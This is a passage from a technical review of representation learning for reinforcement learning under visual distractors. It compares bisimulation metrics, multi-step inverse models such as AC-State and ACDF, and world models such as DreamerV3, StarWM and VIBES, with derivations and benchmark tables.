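Comparing complete agents does not isolate the effect of each loss, because a better encoder leads to a better policy, which then collects different data. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues trained a second encoder that had no influence on the agent. A SAC agent collected experience using its own encoder, and the second encoder learned from the same experience using only one method's metric loss. Where that loss needed a model to predict the next encoded state, they trained the model separately and blocked its gradient from reaching the encoder. For comparison, they trained other isolated encoders with self-prediction alone, with self-prediction and reward prediction, or with SAC's value loss.

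On the six state-based tasks, the metric losses removed some noise, but self-prediction alone generally removed more. Layer normalisation substantially raised the denoising factor of the self-predictive encoders but helped the metric encoders only modestly. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement. This result is the study's most direct evidence that the distances did not cause the robustness credited to them.

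Adding reward prediction to self-prediction also gave only a limited improvement in the denoising factor. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) reports a similar result for a navigation task, where the reward-prediction loss fell almost to zero early in training and the reward term had a negligible effect on the code. Its main experiments therefore use only the transition part of the bisimulation objective.

Isolation removes any benefit that a metric might bring by improving the policy and therefore the data it collects. The noise in these six tasks was also resampled at every step, which suits self-prediction.

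### Backgrounds the agents had never seen

Most earlier papers trained agents on some videos and tested them on others. Luo and colleagues repeated this test on all 14 image tasks, using 817 clips for training and 90 for testing. The clips were filmed from or around moving cars, and each simulated environment used four or five of them during a training run.

With grey videos, even SAC lost little return on the unseen clips, so the researchers question whether this setting needs a metric loss. Coloured videos caused a significantly larger drop. SAC and DeepMDP remained competitive with the metric methods in both settings.

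All the agents struggled when they were trained with one still photograph as the background and tested with another. The photograph never changes during training, so the agent has no evidence that it can change, even though a still photograph looks like an easier distraction than a video. The encoder in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, which had seen only one table, failed in the same way. The variety of the training backgrounds seems to matter more here than the choice among these seven methods.

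### Why the theoretical guarantee does not apply

In an Exogenous Block MDP, the original bisimulation metric gives distance 0 to any two observations of the same task-relevant state. None of the five methods uses this version, because searching over all actions takes too much computation. DBC and DBC-normed use the on-policy metric instead.

Luo and colleagues prove that the on-policy metric removes noise if the policy ignores the noise. The metric is computed in rounds, starting with all distances at 0, and the proof is by induction on these rounds. Because the policy ignores the noise, two observations of the same state get the same action probabilities, so their expected rewards are equal. Their next observations can be paired so that each pair shares a state, and those pairs were at distance 0 in the previous round. The distance between the two original observations therefore stays at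 0 in every round.

If the policy reacts to the noise, the guarantee fails, even when the policy is optimal. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a state might have one action that earns 0.9 immediately and ends the episode, and another that earns nothing now and 1 at the next step. Both are worth 0.9, so a policy that takes the first by day and the second by night is optimal, even if only the light differs. But the immediate rewards differ by 0.9 and the next-step rewards by 1, so the on-policy metric gives a distance between day and night of 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8.

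This makes the guarantee circular in practice, because the policy acts on the encoder's output and is certain to ignore the noise only if the encoder has already removed it. MICo can also give a state a positive distance from itself, so it isn't guaranteed to place two observations of the same state together.

The published implementations also depart from the theory. They compare rewards from stored experience collected by older policies, and they rely on an imperfect model of the next code. DBC's implementation replaces the absolute difference in reward with a Huber distance, which is half the square of any difference below 1. Rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 count as 0.02 apart instead of 0.2. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had already pointed out that DBC's loss mixes two ways of measuring distance and falls outside the conditions under which a unique metric is known to exist.

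### Earlier audits of control from images

Tomar and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about DBC four years earlier, on six image tasks with video distractors. Their baseline, which was much like DeepMDP, added reward prediction and prediction of the next latent code to SAC, and it outperformed DBC. Their comparison was less controlled because they took DBC's scores from the DBC paper, which used a different architecture, whereas Luo and colleagues ran both methods in the same codebase.

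The two studies' results differ on which prediction matters. When Tomar and colleagues removed reward prediction, the encoder collapsed towards mapping every image to the same code. Removing next-code prediction lowered performance only slightly on most tasks. The type of noise may explain the difference, since a model can predict the next frame of a video but not the next draw of random noise. In the later study, DeepMDP also took its prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which may have helped prevent collapse.

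In another experiment in the 2021 audit, performance dropped significantly when the reward predictor had no hidden layer between the representation and its output. The researchers suggest that such a predictor pushes the representation to keep only what determines the immediate reward. A running robot's reward may depend only on how its centre of mass moves, but its policy also needs the angles and velocities of the joints.

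The same audit found a flaw in how these tasks test data augmentation. Randomly cropping the images worked well with distractors, but the robot always stood in the centre, so cropping removed only background. The average normalised score for cropping on two tasks fell from 0.34 to 0.30 when the researchers moved the robot off-centre, and to 0.23 when they zoomed the camera out. The standard scores are noisy, with a margin of 0.14 for cropping, but the result still suggests that the layout of a test can make an algorithm look more robust than it is.

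### What defenders of bisimulation can still argue

The 370-configuration study tested simplified versions of some methods. DBC-normed lacked two of its original components, and SimSR used one model of the next latent code instead of several. MICo ran with smaller networks and a different reward scale than in its original implementation. These choices make it easier to isolate the effect of the distances, but they may understate what the complete methods can do. The study also kept settings tuned for images on the state-based tasks. It tested only continuous control with SAC, so its results do not contradict MICo's gains on Atari games.

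Revised distance metrics may also perform better. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 metric improved returns on plain backgrounds, but a test like Luo and colleagues' isolated setting would show whether it also removes more noise than self-prediction.

The strongest defence of bisimulation separates the relation from the distances. DeepMDP's losses target the relation's two conditions, so its success supports the underlying idea. VIBES, a 2026 world model by Freed and colleagues, also targets these conditions. It trains the code to predict the reward, and to predict the next code as well as a second network can from the full history of observations. On six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, which varies backgrounds, colours and camera positions, VIBES averaged 701, compared with 68 for DBC.

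An ablation of VIBES also fits the findings about self-prediction. Without its second network, the method predicts only rewards and next codes, but it still averaged 606, more than any earlier method in the comparison. Its encoder gives every code's mean a length of 1 and adds a fixed amount of noise. This limits how much the code can hold, which is what pushes the encoder to discard distractors. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't guarantee the removal of distractors, because a code that kept the entire history would also satisfy it.

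Predictable backgrounds remain difficult for any method that learns to predict its own codes. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) finds that bisimulation representations retain noise that is correlated over time, and identifies the learned transition model as the likely main source. DBC's loss suggests how this can happen. Suppose two codes differ only in their background, by an amount Δ, and the model predicts that a fraction ρ of this difference will remain at the next step. The target distance is then γρΔ. For independent noise, ρ is 0, so the target is immediately 0. For a background that persists fully, ρ is 1, so with γ = 0.99 each round of training removes only 1% of the difference, and 37% remains after 100 rounds. The exact metric gives the two observations a distance of 0, but an encoder may retain much of the background for a long time before its distance reaches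 that value.

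## Multi-step inverse models: keeping only what the agent can control

A representation trained to predict its own next value can keep encoding a background that changes predictably. Inverse models avoid this problem by predicting what the agent did between an earlier and a later observation. A video playing behind a robot may be easy to predict, but it doesn't help the network infer whether the robot's arm moved left or right. Training requires recorded actions but no rewards.

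### Why uncontrollable noise drops out

The argument uses the Exogenous Block MDP, in which one part of the hidden state, s, responds to the agent and the other, ξ, changes on its own. Let x be an observation, a the action taken there, and x′ the observation k steps later. If the agent's choices do not depend on ξ, then

P(x′|x,a) = q(x′|s′,ξ′) · P(s′|s,a) · P(ξ′|ξ)

where q is the probability of the image given the hidden state. Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of the action, with π as the policy that collected the data:

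P(a|x,x′) = π(a|s) P(s′|s,a) / Σ_b π(b|s) P(s′|s,b)

The factors for the image and the noise are the same for every action, so they cancel. The best possible prediction therefore depends only on s and s′.

The condition on the agent's choices is essential because if the robot moved left whenever the television showed something red, the picture would help predict the action. Random actions prevent this, much as random assignment removes confounding from a medical trial.

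The cancellation shows only that the noise is unnecessary for predicting the action. An encoder that copied the whole image would predict it equally well, so the method also needs a way to discard information the prediction doesn't need.

Efroni and colleagues did this with predictive path elimination (PPE), which keeps a list of action sequences and extends them by one action at a time. The agent runs a randomly chosen sequence, and a classifier learns to tell from the final image which sequence it was. If two sequences end in the same s, the classifier can't distinguish them, and PPE deletes one. The list therefore keeps one route to each controllable state. The number of episodes required grows in proportion to

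S²A²H · log(|F|SAH/δ)

where S is the number of controllable states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode, |F| the number of classifiers under consideration and δ the permitted chance of failure. The number of noise states doesn't appear in the formula.

Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a "combination lock", where the agent earns the full reward only by choosing the right one of ten actions at every step. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps despite added noise. An agent with a one-step inverse model failed even at 5 steps, and so did one with a bisimulation metric, which could go many episodes without a reward to learn from. But PPE's guarantee requires nearly deterministic dynamics and a nearly fixed starting state, so that a given sequence of actions almost always leads to the same place.

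### AC-State: predicting the first action across a gap

Lamb and colleagues removed the need for restarts. Their method, AC-State (Agent Control-Endogenous State), can learn from one long recording. It picks a random step t and a random gap k between 1 and K, then trains the encoder f with the loss

L = −log P( aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ); k )

The network predicts only the first of the k actions. With k = 1, the encoder needs to record only the action's immediate effect, but a larger k requires information about where the action leads later. Later actions may undo the first, so the prediction often can't be certain, but any improvement on guessing lowers the loss.

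In theory, AC-State then selects the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those that reach the lowest loss. In practice, it limits the code with a Gaussian information bottleneck, which penalises information the code keeps about the image, and vector quantisation, which replaces each code with the nearest entry in a finite list.

Lamb and colleagues state that, with unlimited data, the smallest such encoder recovers s exactly, apart from the names of the states. Besides the Block MDP's condition that each image determines its hidden state, they assume that:

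- there are finitely many controllable states;
- the controllable part of the state changes deterministically;
- the noise evolves independently of the agent's actions;
- the agent can get from any controllable state to any other within D steps;
- the policy that collects the data ignores the noise and tries every action in every controllable state.

The first assumption excludes continuous control, and the fourth excludes irreversible events such as a robot breaking.

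### Why one step is not enough

The robot arm in Lamb and colleagues' main experiment moves around a three-by-three grid of positions, with walls between some of them. A simplified version has four actions: up, down, left and right. In this version, walls separate the three positions in the middle row, so the arm can change column only in the top or bottom row. A blocked move leaves the arm where it is.

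A one-step inverse model can give all three middle positions the same code without predicting the action any less accurately. If the arm goes from the top row to "middle", the action was down, and if it goes from "middle" to the top row, the action was up. If it stays in "middle", the action was left or right with equal probability, whichever of the three positions it was in.

Now let the gap be two steps, with random actions, and start the arm at the top centre. It can finish in the middle row in five equally likely ways:

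| First action | Second action | Final position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Down | Middle left |
| Right | Down | Middle right |
| Up | Down | Centre |
| Down | Left | Centre |
| Down | Right | Centre |

The model can predict the first action correctly in four of the five cases if the three positions have separate codes, but in only two if they share a code, because its best prediction is then always "down". Merging the positions now raises the loss, so training separates them.

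### A counterexample to the guarantee

*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) identifies a gap in AC-State's proof. The proof assumes that, for every pair of states, the agent can reach both from some common starting state in the same number of steps, and that this number is at most D.

Their counterexample has four states. From state 1, the agent can go left to state 2 or right to state 4. In the other states, both actions have the same effect. State 2 leads to state 3, and states 3 and 4 lead back to state 1. The agent needs at most three steps to get from any state to any other, for example from state 4 to state 3, so D is 3. The table shows where the agent can be after leaving state 1.

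| Steps since state 1 | If the first action was left | If the first action was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 or 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 3 |

States 3 and 4 don't appear in the same row until the fourth step. The network is given k, so with K = 3 it never has to distinguish them, and the smallest encoder merges them. Reaching state 4 after four steps means the first action was left, and reaching state 3 means it was right, so merging them would raise the loss if K were 4. The merge at K = 3 would matter if the two states gave different rewards.

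Levine and colleagues proved that a maximum gap of 2D² + D is always enough if some common starting point exists. That is 21 steps in this example, although four suffice. Some pairs of states have no common starting point. For example, if an agent must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step, it can't reach a black square and a white square from the same start in the same number of steps. Comparing final positions at a fixed gap therefore never separates the two colours, however large K is.

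The repaired method, ACDF, uses the longer gap and adds a forward model g that predicts the next code:

−log g( f(xₜ₊₁) | f(xₜ), aₜ )

If two states share a code but the same action takes them to different codes, g can't predict the result with certainty, and the loss rises. The longer gap is still necessary because this term doesn't help in the four-state example, where states 3 and 4 both lead to state 1. Levine and colleagues prove that, with both changes, any encoder with the lowest possible loss is correct.

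They tested the repair on images of mazes. On an ordinary maze, AC-State and ACDF both succeeded in all 20 training runs. On a maze with periodic movement, like the chessboard, AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19. Levine and colleagues describe AC-State's failures as edge cases, since K = D should be enough if the agent can stay in place in at least one state. Lamb and colleagues' robot had several such states, because a blocked move left the arm where it was.

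### Nine robot positions and nine mazes

Lamb and colleagues collected 14,000 samples by moving a real robot arm at random for six hours. The camera images also showed a television playing a video at double speed, flashing lights, a lamp that changed colour, four drinking-bird toys and people walking past. They then measured how accurately a small network could recover the arm's true position from each method's code, and compared the movements implied by the codes with the real ones.

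| Method | Position accuracy | Error in predicted movements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder | 20.8% | 82.2% |
| Prediction of the next image | 21.3% | 76.4% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1% | 66.1% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The one-step model also discarded the distractors, but it merged the three middle positions, as the theory predicts. This result is good evidence that the longer gap caused AC-State's improvement. The autoencoder merged positions that looked alike.

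The experiment used only nine positions, and it measured the quality of the code rather than the return of a policy in a changed room. The researchers moved or removed distractors in the last half hour of recording but did not report separate results for that period.

In a second experiment, the learner saw nine mazes side by side, each with its own agent, and controlled only one of the agents. AC-State recovered that agent's position almost perfectly from 3,000 samples. The researchers then added actions that sent the agent back to the start, so an agent acting at random reached no more than a quarter of the maze. A version of AC-State that chose rarely visited codes as goals reached all 68 positions within 25,000 samples, while agents that used the three non-inverse methods from the robot experiment reached between 20 and 25 positions.

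This version used 77 to 79 codes for the 68 positions by the end, so the practical bottleneck doesn't find exactly the smallest encoder. With only 50 codes allowed, the agent explored 81% of the maze. Choosing goals from learned codes can also break an assumption of the guarantee, because any noise still in the encoder may influence the actions.

### Traffic lights and other things no action can change

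The right action can depend on things an agent can't control, such as a traffic light that a driver can't change, or a marked spot that an agent is told to reach but may be unable to move. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, use the traffic light as an example and prove that inverse objectives do not always keep enough information to act well.

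Predicting the current reward as well doesn't always solve this. Two states may give the same reward now but require different actions to reach a later reward. If each possible next state still reveals which action the agent took, an encoder can merge the two states without increasing either loss.

The fruit rooms show how serious the problem can be. An agent that acts at random can pick up an orange or an apple in the same way. Neither the wall colour nor the kind of fruit helps an inverse model predict the action, so its code need not keep either. If the code drops the kind of fruit, a policy that reads only this code has to treat all fruit alike.

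*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tested such a case with tiny synthetic images. At each step, a patch in one corner randomly took one of two values, and the agent earned a reward if its action matched the patch. The study then measured how well a simple classifier could predict the patch's value from each method's encoding, with 0.50 as chance.

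| Training signal | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting the next code | 0.51 |
| Inverse model, random actions | 0.52 |
| Inverse model, mostly correct actions | 1.00 |
| Predicting the next code, with reward labels | 1.00 |
| Reconstructing the image | 1.00 |

Reconstruction also kept the irrelevant features that Pendharkar tested, whereas the version with reward labels dropped them. Accuracy reached 0.77 with 2% of steps labelled and 1.00 with 5%, so only a few steps needed labels. These environments are too simple to show how common the problem is, but they isolate its cause.

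The third row of the table matters for recorded data. If a driver stops at red lights, training an inverse model on the recordings favours keeping the light's colour, because it helps predict the driver's actions. The same effect can preserve a spurious feature. If the recordings came from an agent that picked up fruit mainly in blue rooms, wall colour would also help predict its actions. Random actions remove both the misleading link and the useful one.

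When rewards depend on uncontrollable features, Efroni and colleagues suggest using PPE's action sequences to explore and then training a policy on the full observations. The amount of data required still depends on the number of controllable states, not the amount of noise. However, the policy then receives every nuisance factor in the image, so the representation does not stop it from relying on a spurious one.

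### Sensorimotor World Models

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, applied inverse models to continuous actions such as the movements of a robot gripper. Their model, SMWM, learns from recorded images and actions without rewards. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the next observation's code instead of its pixels. The loss is

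L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ‖âₜ − aₜ‖²

Here ẑₜ₊₁ is the code predicted from the current code and action, and âₜ is the action inferred from two successive codes. The second term discourages the encoder from mapping every image to the same point, because the network could only predict the average action if all codes were identical.

Ivashkov and colleagues first trained SMWM on images of coloured dots. When the agent controlled one dot and another moved at random, almost all the variation in the 64-number code lay along two directions, which matched the controlled dot's two coordinates. With six controllable coordinates and a random dot, the code used six directions.

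In another test, a triangle moved and turned, but the recorded actions covered only its movement. Images reconstructed from the code showed a blur in the right place. When the actions also covered turning, the reconstructions showed a sharp triangle at the right angle.

The random dot is an easy distractor to exclude, because storing it would help with neither prediction. A steadily moving object is harder to exclude, as it is for other self-predictive methods.

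For control, a planner tries out action sequences in the learned model and picks the one whose predicted final code is closest to the code of a goal image. On a cube-moving task, SMWM succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 59% for a model that used a different loss, SIGReg, to keep its codes spread out. The two did about equally well on three simpler tasks. SMWM needed a separate value of λ for each task, and the best value for one task made it fail almost completely on another.

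SMWM's codes were less accurate about a block that the agent could move only by pushing it. A small network could explain 88% of the variation in the block's angle from SMWM's codes, compared with 99% from the SIGReg model's codes. The one-step loss may be responsible, because the agent's own movement reveals the action even if the code omits the block.

Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, later trained and tested SMWM on the same four tasks with coloured rectangles sliding along the edges of the image. With two rectangles, it still succeeded in at least 84% of attempts on three tasks, but in only 10% on Reacher, a task with a thin two-jointed arm. With 64 rectangles, its success rate on a block-pushing task fell from 86% to 27%. Byrd and colleagues' own model, which stores controllable and uncontrollable features separately, still succeeded in 57% of attempts.

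In their experiments, success on the cube task stayed the same even when the robot was outside the picture, because the commands set the gripper's position directly and the planner needed only the goal image. We can therefore learn little from the cube result about how reliably the encoder recognises the current scene.

Ivashkov and colleagues do not claim that AC-State's guarantee holds for SMWM. The older proofs require a finite number of states, deterministic controllable dynamics, a multi-step loss and a bottleneck that selects the smallest encoder. SMWM has continuous states and actions, possibly random dynamics, a one-step loss and no limit on the number of distinct codes. Ivashkov and colleagues also warn that a biased data-collecting policy could link actions to uncontrollable distractors, which the encoder might then keep.

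They suggest multi-step losses as future work. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) describes one that reconstructs every action in a sequence from the sequence's first and last codes, whereas AC-State predicts only the first action. The multi-step loss is meant to preserve unstable features of the state, such as the tilt of a pole that is starting to fall.

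## World models under moving backgrounds

Sensorimotor World Models predict the code of the next image without reconstructing the image. The Dreamer family, the best-known world models in reinforcement learning, trains on reconstruction. A Dreamer agent learns a simulator of its environment from stored experience, then improves its policy on episodes generated by the simulator. This works very well when the background is plain, but much less well when a video is playing in the background.

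### Why reconstruction favours the background

DreamerV3, the version that most recent papers use for comparison, keeps a memory hₜ of the past and a code zₜ for what the current image adds. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, write its loss as

L = −log p(oₜ|hₜ,zₜ) − log p(rₜ|hₜ,zₜ) − log p(cₜ|hₜ,zₜ) + β · D_KL( q(zₜ|hₜ,oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ|hₜ) )

The first three terms measure errors in the image oₜ, the reward rₜ and a flag cₜ for whether the episode continues. The last term compares the code, which depends on the current image, with a prediction of it made from memory alone. The code and the prediction need to be close because an imagined episode contains no images.

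The image term of the loss adds up errors over all the pixels, so a region's influence on the encoder grows with its area. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, while the reward is a single number. If the robot fills 5% of the image and errors are equal everywhere, the background contributes 19 times as much to the image term as the robot does. When the code is too small to hold everything, storing the background often lowers the loss more than storing the exact angle of a thin leg.

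Dreamer also assumes that the current latent state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the current image. Earlier frames of a background video help to predict the current image, so Freed and colleagues argue that this assumption pushes the model to store information about the video in that state.

Zhang and colleagues show the effect in NoisyShape, a small test world without rewards. A shape appears in front of random video frames, and the agent's actions change its colour, type and size. Its position is random at every step, so storing the position cannot help predict anything later. DreamerV3's latent code nevertheless recorded the position almost exactly, because the position affects the pixel errors. After 15 imagined steps, the model had lost most of its information about the shape's type.

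Reconstruction does have an advantage when rewards are rare, because the agent can learn from images even when it receives no reward. Tomar and colleagues suggest reconstructing only the relevant parts of the image, but regard finding those parts as an open problem.

### The Distracting Control Suite

Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, built a standard test for this problem by adding three kinds of distraction to the DeepMind Control tasks:

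- A natural video plays behind the robot, forwards and then backwards, so the picture never jumps.
- The colours of all the bodies in the scene start at random values near the originals and then drift.
- The camera starts at a random angle, distance and tilt and then moves.

The "easy" version uses four videos, shifts each colour channel by at most 10% of its range and turns the camera by up to 9 degrees. The "medium" version doubles all three numbers. The distractions can also stay fixed within an episode.

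None of these distractors predicts reward, so the suite tests independent nuisance factors, as the 370-configuration study did. The moving camera makes the suite harder because an encoder cannot simply filter out a change of viewpoint.

SAC with randomly cropped images averaged 836 on the six tasks without distractors, 270 on the easy version with moving distractors and 89 on the medium one. With the same cropping, QT-Opt, which learns the values of actions and searches for the best one, averaged 820, 343 and 103. On the medium version, these agents barely beat an agent whose camera faced away from the robot.

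The distractions also do more harm together than their separate effects would predict. On the easy version, SAC kept 72% of its score when only the camera moved, 80% when only the colours changed and 75% when only the background videos played. If these effects were independent, SAC would have kept 43% with all three together, but it kept 32%. An agent that copes with background videos alone may therefore still fail when the camera moves too.

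### Splitting the latent state

One response is to keep reconstructing the whole image but give the background a model of its own. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021), the method, TIA, trains a task model and a distractor model side by side. Each produces an image, and a learned mask M blends them pixel by pixel:

ô = M · ô⁺ + (1 − M) · ô⁻

The task model produces the image ô⁺, and the distractor model produces ô⁻. The task model also learns to predict reward, while training discourages the distractor model from encoding information about reward. The policy takes only the task model's state as input.

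The distractor model can avoid carrying information about the reward by storing nothing, leaving the task model to reconstruct the whole scene. TIA therefore gives the distractor model a second decoder that must reconstruct the entire image without the task model, which forces the distractor model to store the background.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* that the mask suits a video behind a robot but not a shaky camera, which also changes the robot's pixels. TIA also assumes that the task and the distractors evolve independently. This assumption holds when a person just walks past the robot, but fails if the person steps aside when the arm approaches.

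Denoised MDP (2022) sorts information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. The policy receives only information that meets both criteria. This removes objects that the agent can control but that don't affect the reward, which TIA has no specific means of identifying. However, Sun and colleagues note that the method tends to overlook anything the agent cannot control, even if it affects the reward. A traffic light would be an example. Denoised MDP also still reconstructs pixels, which they suggest is a reason for its moderate results with distractors.

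### Removing the decoder

Simply deleting Dreamer's image loss works badly, because reward alone gives the encoder too little to learn from. Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, replace it with a limit on how much information the latent state may take from the images. The method looks for the state that reveals most about the rewards within that limit. In its practical form, it solves

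maximise Σₜ log q(rₜ|zₜ), subject to Σₜ D_KL( p(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ,xₜ₊₁) ‖ q(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ) ) ≤ ε

Here x is the encoded image. The divergence compares the state inferred from the new image with the state predicted without it. If the state stored a television picture that changed at random, no prediction could match it, so the picture would increase the divergence, which is limited to ε, without improving the reward predictions. An unexpected event that affects reward also increases the divergence, but it is worth storing because it improves those predictions. As with other self-predictive methods, there is less pressure to remove a smoothly playing video because it is easier to predict.

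RePo's encoder handles the variation seen in training, but Zhu and colleagues say that it is not invariant under a large shift. For a very different scene, they adjust only the image encoder, using mostly unlabelled images, and leave the dynamics model and policy unchanged. The adjustment moves the new encodings into the range of the old ones but does not force them to occur at the same frequencies, because the agent may visit states more or less often in the new scene. This requires more data and training than zero-shot transfer, but much less than learning the task again.

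HRSSM, Sun and colleagues' method, masks random blocks of the video, each covering a patch of the image over several frames. One branch of the model encodes the masked video, while a slowly updated copy encodes the full one. Training pulls the two latent states together, so the model must fill in missing content in the latent space instead of in pixels. A second loss is based on the bisimulation metric.

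Neither part was enough alone. With only the bisimulation loss, the agent usually did worst and failed to learn Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm must touch a target. With only the masking, it matched the full method on almost half the tasks. On the pole swing-up task, HRSSM did slightly worse than RePo and DeepMDP, perhaps because the masking hides random blocks, regardless of which pixels matter, and can cover the thin pole.

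### Attending to selected regions

Two methods from 2026 try to learn which pixels those are. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid and predicts from the model's previous latent state how strongly to attend to each cell. It dims the cells with low attention before the image reaches the encoder, and the decoder reconstructs only the dimmed image. A small penalty on total attention encourages the model to leave cells out. A second network has to infer the agent's last action from the change between frames, which keeps the model from blanking the whole image.

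| Average return over six tasks | TaskSense | DreamerV3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain background | 708 | 777 |
| Random video frames | 490 | 397 |

Islam and Huber say that TaskSense matches DreamerV3 on plain backgrounds, but it scored 474 on the walker running task, against 724 for DreamerV3. With distractors, TaskSense had the higher average on all six tasks, although most of the improvement came from three of them, and both agents failed almost completely on the hopper. The background changed to a new, randomly drawn frame at every step, while the camera and colours stayed fixed. This is the easiest kind of background to filter out with an inverse model or a prediction loss.

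Zhang and colleagues' StarWM attends to encoded features instead of raw pixels and passes the attended features to its dynamics model. Everything else goes into a separate stream that helps to reconstruct the image, as in TIA, but plays no part in imagined episodes. Two losses train the attention. One requires the model to infer the agent's action, and the other, a contrastive loss, favours content that stays similar from one frame to the next. The reconstruction loss cannot change where the model attends. When Zhang and colleagues let it do so, performance collapsed with random video frames, which is good evidence that pixel errors draw attention to the wrong places.

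With random background frames, StarWM did best on five of six tasks. With videos played in order, R2-Dreamer, a method without a decoder, did best on most tasks. A continuous video, like the robot, stays similar from frame to frame, so the contrastive loss can make the model encode the video instead of the robot.

Neither loss reliably selects objects that the agent does not move directly. Zhang and colleagues tested Reacher, where the target stays still during an episode, and a task in which the agent catches a ball in a cup. They also tried StarWM-R, which lets reward prediction train the attention too. These are average returns from three training runs:

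| Task | Background | StarWM | StarWM-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | Random frames | 690 | 657 |
| Reacher | Video in order | 391 | 789 |
| Ball in cup | Random frames | 98 | 303 |
| Ball in cup | Video in order | 114 | 304 |

When the background consists of random frames, the still target is the most stable thing in the picture apart from the arm, so the contrastive loss keeps it in the representation. When the background is a continuous video, the representation encodes the video instead of the target, and the return drops by almost half. Adding reward prediction brings the target back into the representation because the agent earns reward only by reaching it. The ball remains difficult even with reward prediction, possibly because it is small compared with a cell of StarWM's attention grid.

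### The VIBES objective

VIBES, the world model by Freed and colleagues that the 370-configuration section compared with DBC, uses neither a decoder nor a mask. It starts from the same probabilistic bound as Dreamer but lets each image depend directly on earlier images. The latent state then no longer has to carry the background forward. The true probability of each image given the past appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the bound, so it cancels, and the model never has to learn it. What remains to maximise is

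L = E Σₜ [ log p(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) − log p_adv(sₜ|Hₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) + log p(rₜ|sₜ,aₜ) ]

where sₜ is the latent state and Hₜ₋₁ is the whole history of earlier images, actions and latent states.

The last term, for reward sufficiency, is highest when the state contains everything in the history that helps predict the current reward.

The other two terms are for dynamics sufficiency. Each comes from a network that predicts the next latent state. The dynamics model p receives only the current state and action, while the adversary p_adv receives the full history. If the adversary predicts better, the state is missing information that its future depends on. Suppose the state stores a ball's position but not its direction, and the ball is equally likely to be moving left or right. The dynamics model gives the correct next position a probability of ½. The adversary can infer the direction from earlier images,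 so it gives that position a probability of 1. The difference in log probability is log ½ − log 1 = −0.69. Once the encoder stores the direction, both networks predict the position with certainty and the difference is 0.

Freed and colleagues alternate between training the adversary to predict as well as it can, which lowers L, and training the encoder and dynamics model to close the gap between the dynamics model and the adversary. They prove that the encoder's gradient is correct with the adversary held fixed, provided the adversary is at its optimum. In practice the adversary is only close to its optimum, so they give it a higher learning rate than the encoder and cut off any term in which the dynamics model appears to predict better than the adversary. On the running cheetah, the gap shrank by a factor of about 15 during training but never closed.

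Their main theorem for the practical method splits the objective into three parts:

L = C − Δ − M

C is a constant, and M measures how far the learned dynamics and reward models are from the best ones for that encoder. Δ is the information about the next state and the reward that is in the history but not in the current state. With good enough models, maximising L therefore minimises Δ. If Δ could reach zero, states with the same code would satisfy the bisimulation relation. VIBES adds noise to its codes, so Δ cannot reach zero in any task where reward depends on the history.

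The theorem does not guarantee that the encoder discards distractors. The pressure to discard them comes from the bottleneck, which the theory does not cover.

The bottleneck gives the mean of each 50-number code a length of 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, such a code can carry at most

50 × ½ log₂(1 + 0.02/0.0001) ≈ 191 bits

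per step, whereas an uncompressed image at the resolution VIBES uses takes about 169,000 bits. That rules out storing the picture but not storing which picture it is. With four training videos of 100 frames each, 9 bits would identify the current frame. The limit makes irrelevant detail compete with the robot's pose for precision, so whether the encoder discards the background has to be measured.

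### Results on unseen videos

Freed and colleagues used the easy version of the Distracting Control Suite with all three distractors moving. They trained agents on four background videos for 500,000 steps, then tested them on four new ones. The table gives average returns with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Six-task mean | Reacher-easy | Walker-walk | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
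| VIBES | 701 ± 29 | 930 | 574 | New |
| VIBES without adversary | 606 ± 27 | 925 | 556 | New |
| HRSSM | 599 ± 58 | 598 | 611 | New |
| CoRe | 586 ± 38 | 340 | 744 | Copied |
| VIBES with reconstruction | 417 ± 49 | 360 | 639 | New |
| CURL | 391 ± 22 | 253 | 678 | Copied |
| QT-Opt, random crops | 343 ± 43 | 428 | 109 | Copied |
| DreamerV3 | 277 ± 10 | 332 | 547 | New |
| SAC, random crops | 270 ± 55 | 173 | 249 | Copied |
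| DBC | 68 ± 12 | 89 | 29 | New |

Freed and colleagues copied the scores for QT-Opt and SAC from a 2021 paper by Stone and colleagues, and those for CURL and CoRe, a contrastive method with a recurrent model, from another 2021 paper. They also copied scores for two weaker agents not shown in the table. They ran HRSSM, DreamerV3 and DBC themselves, with five training runs each, so those comparisons are more reliable.

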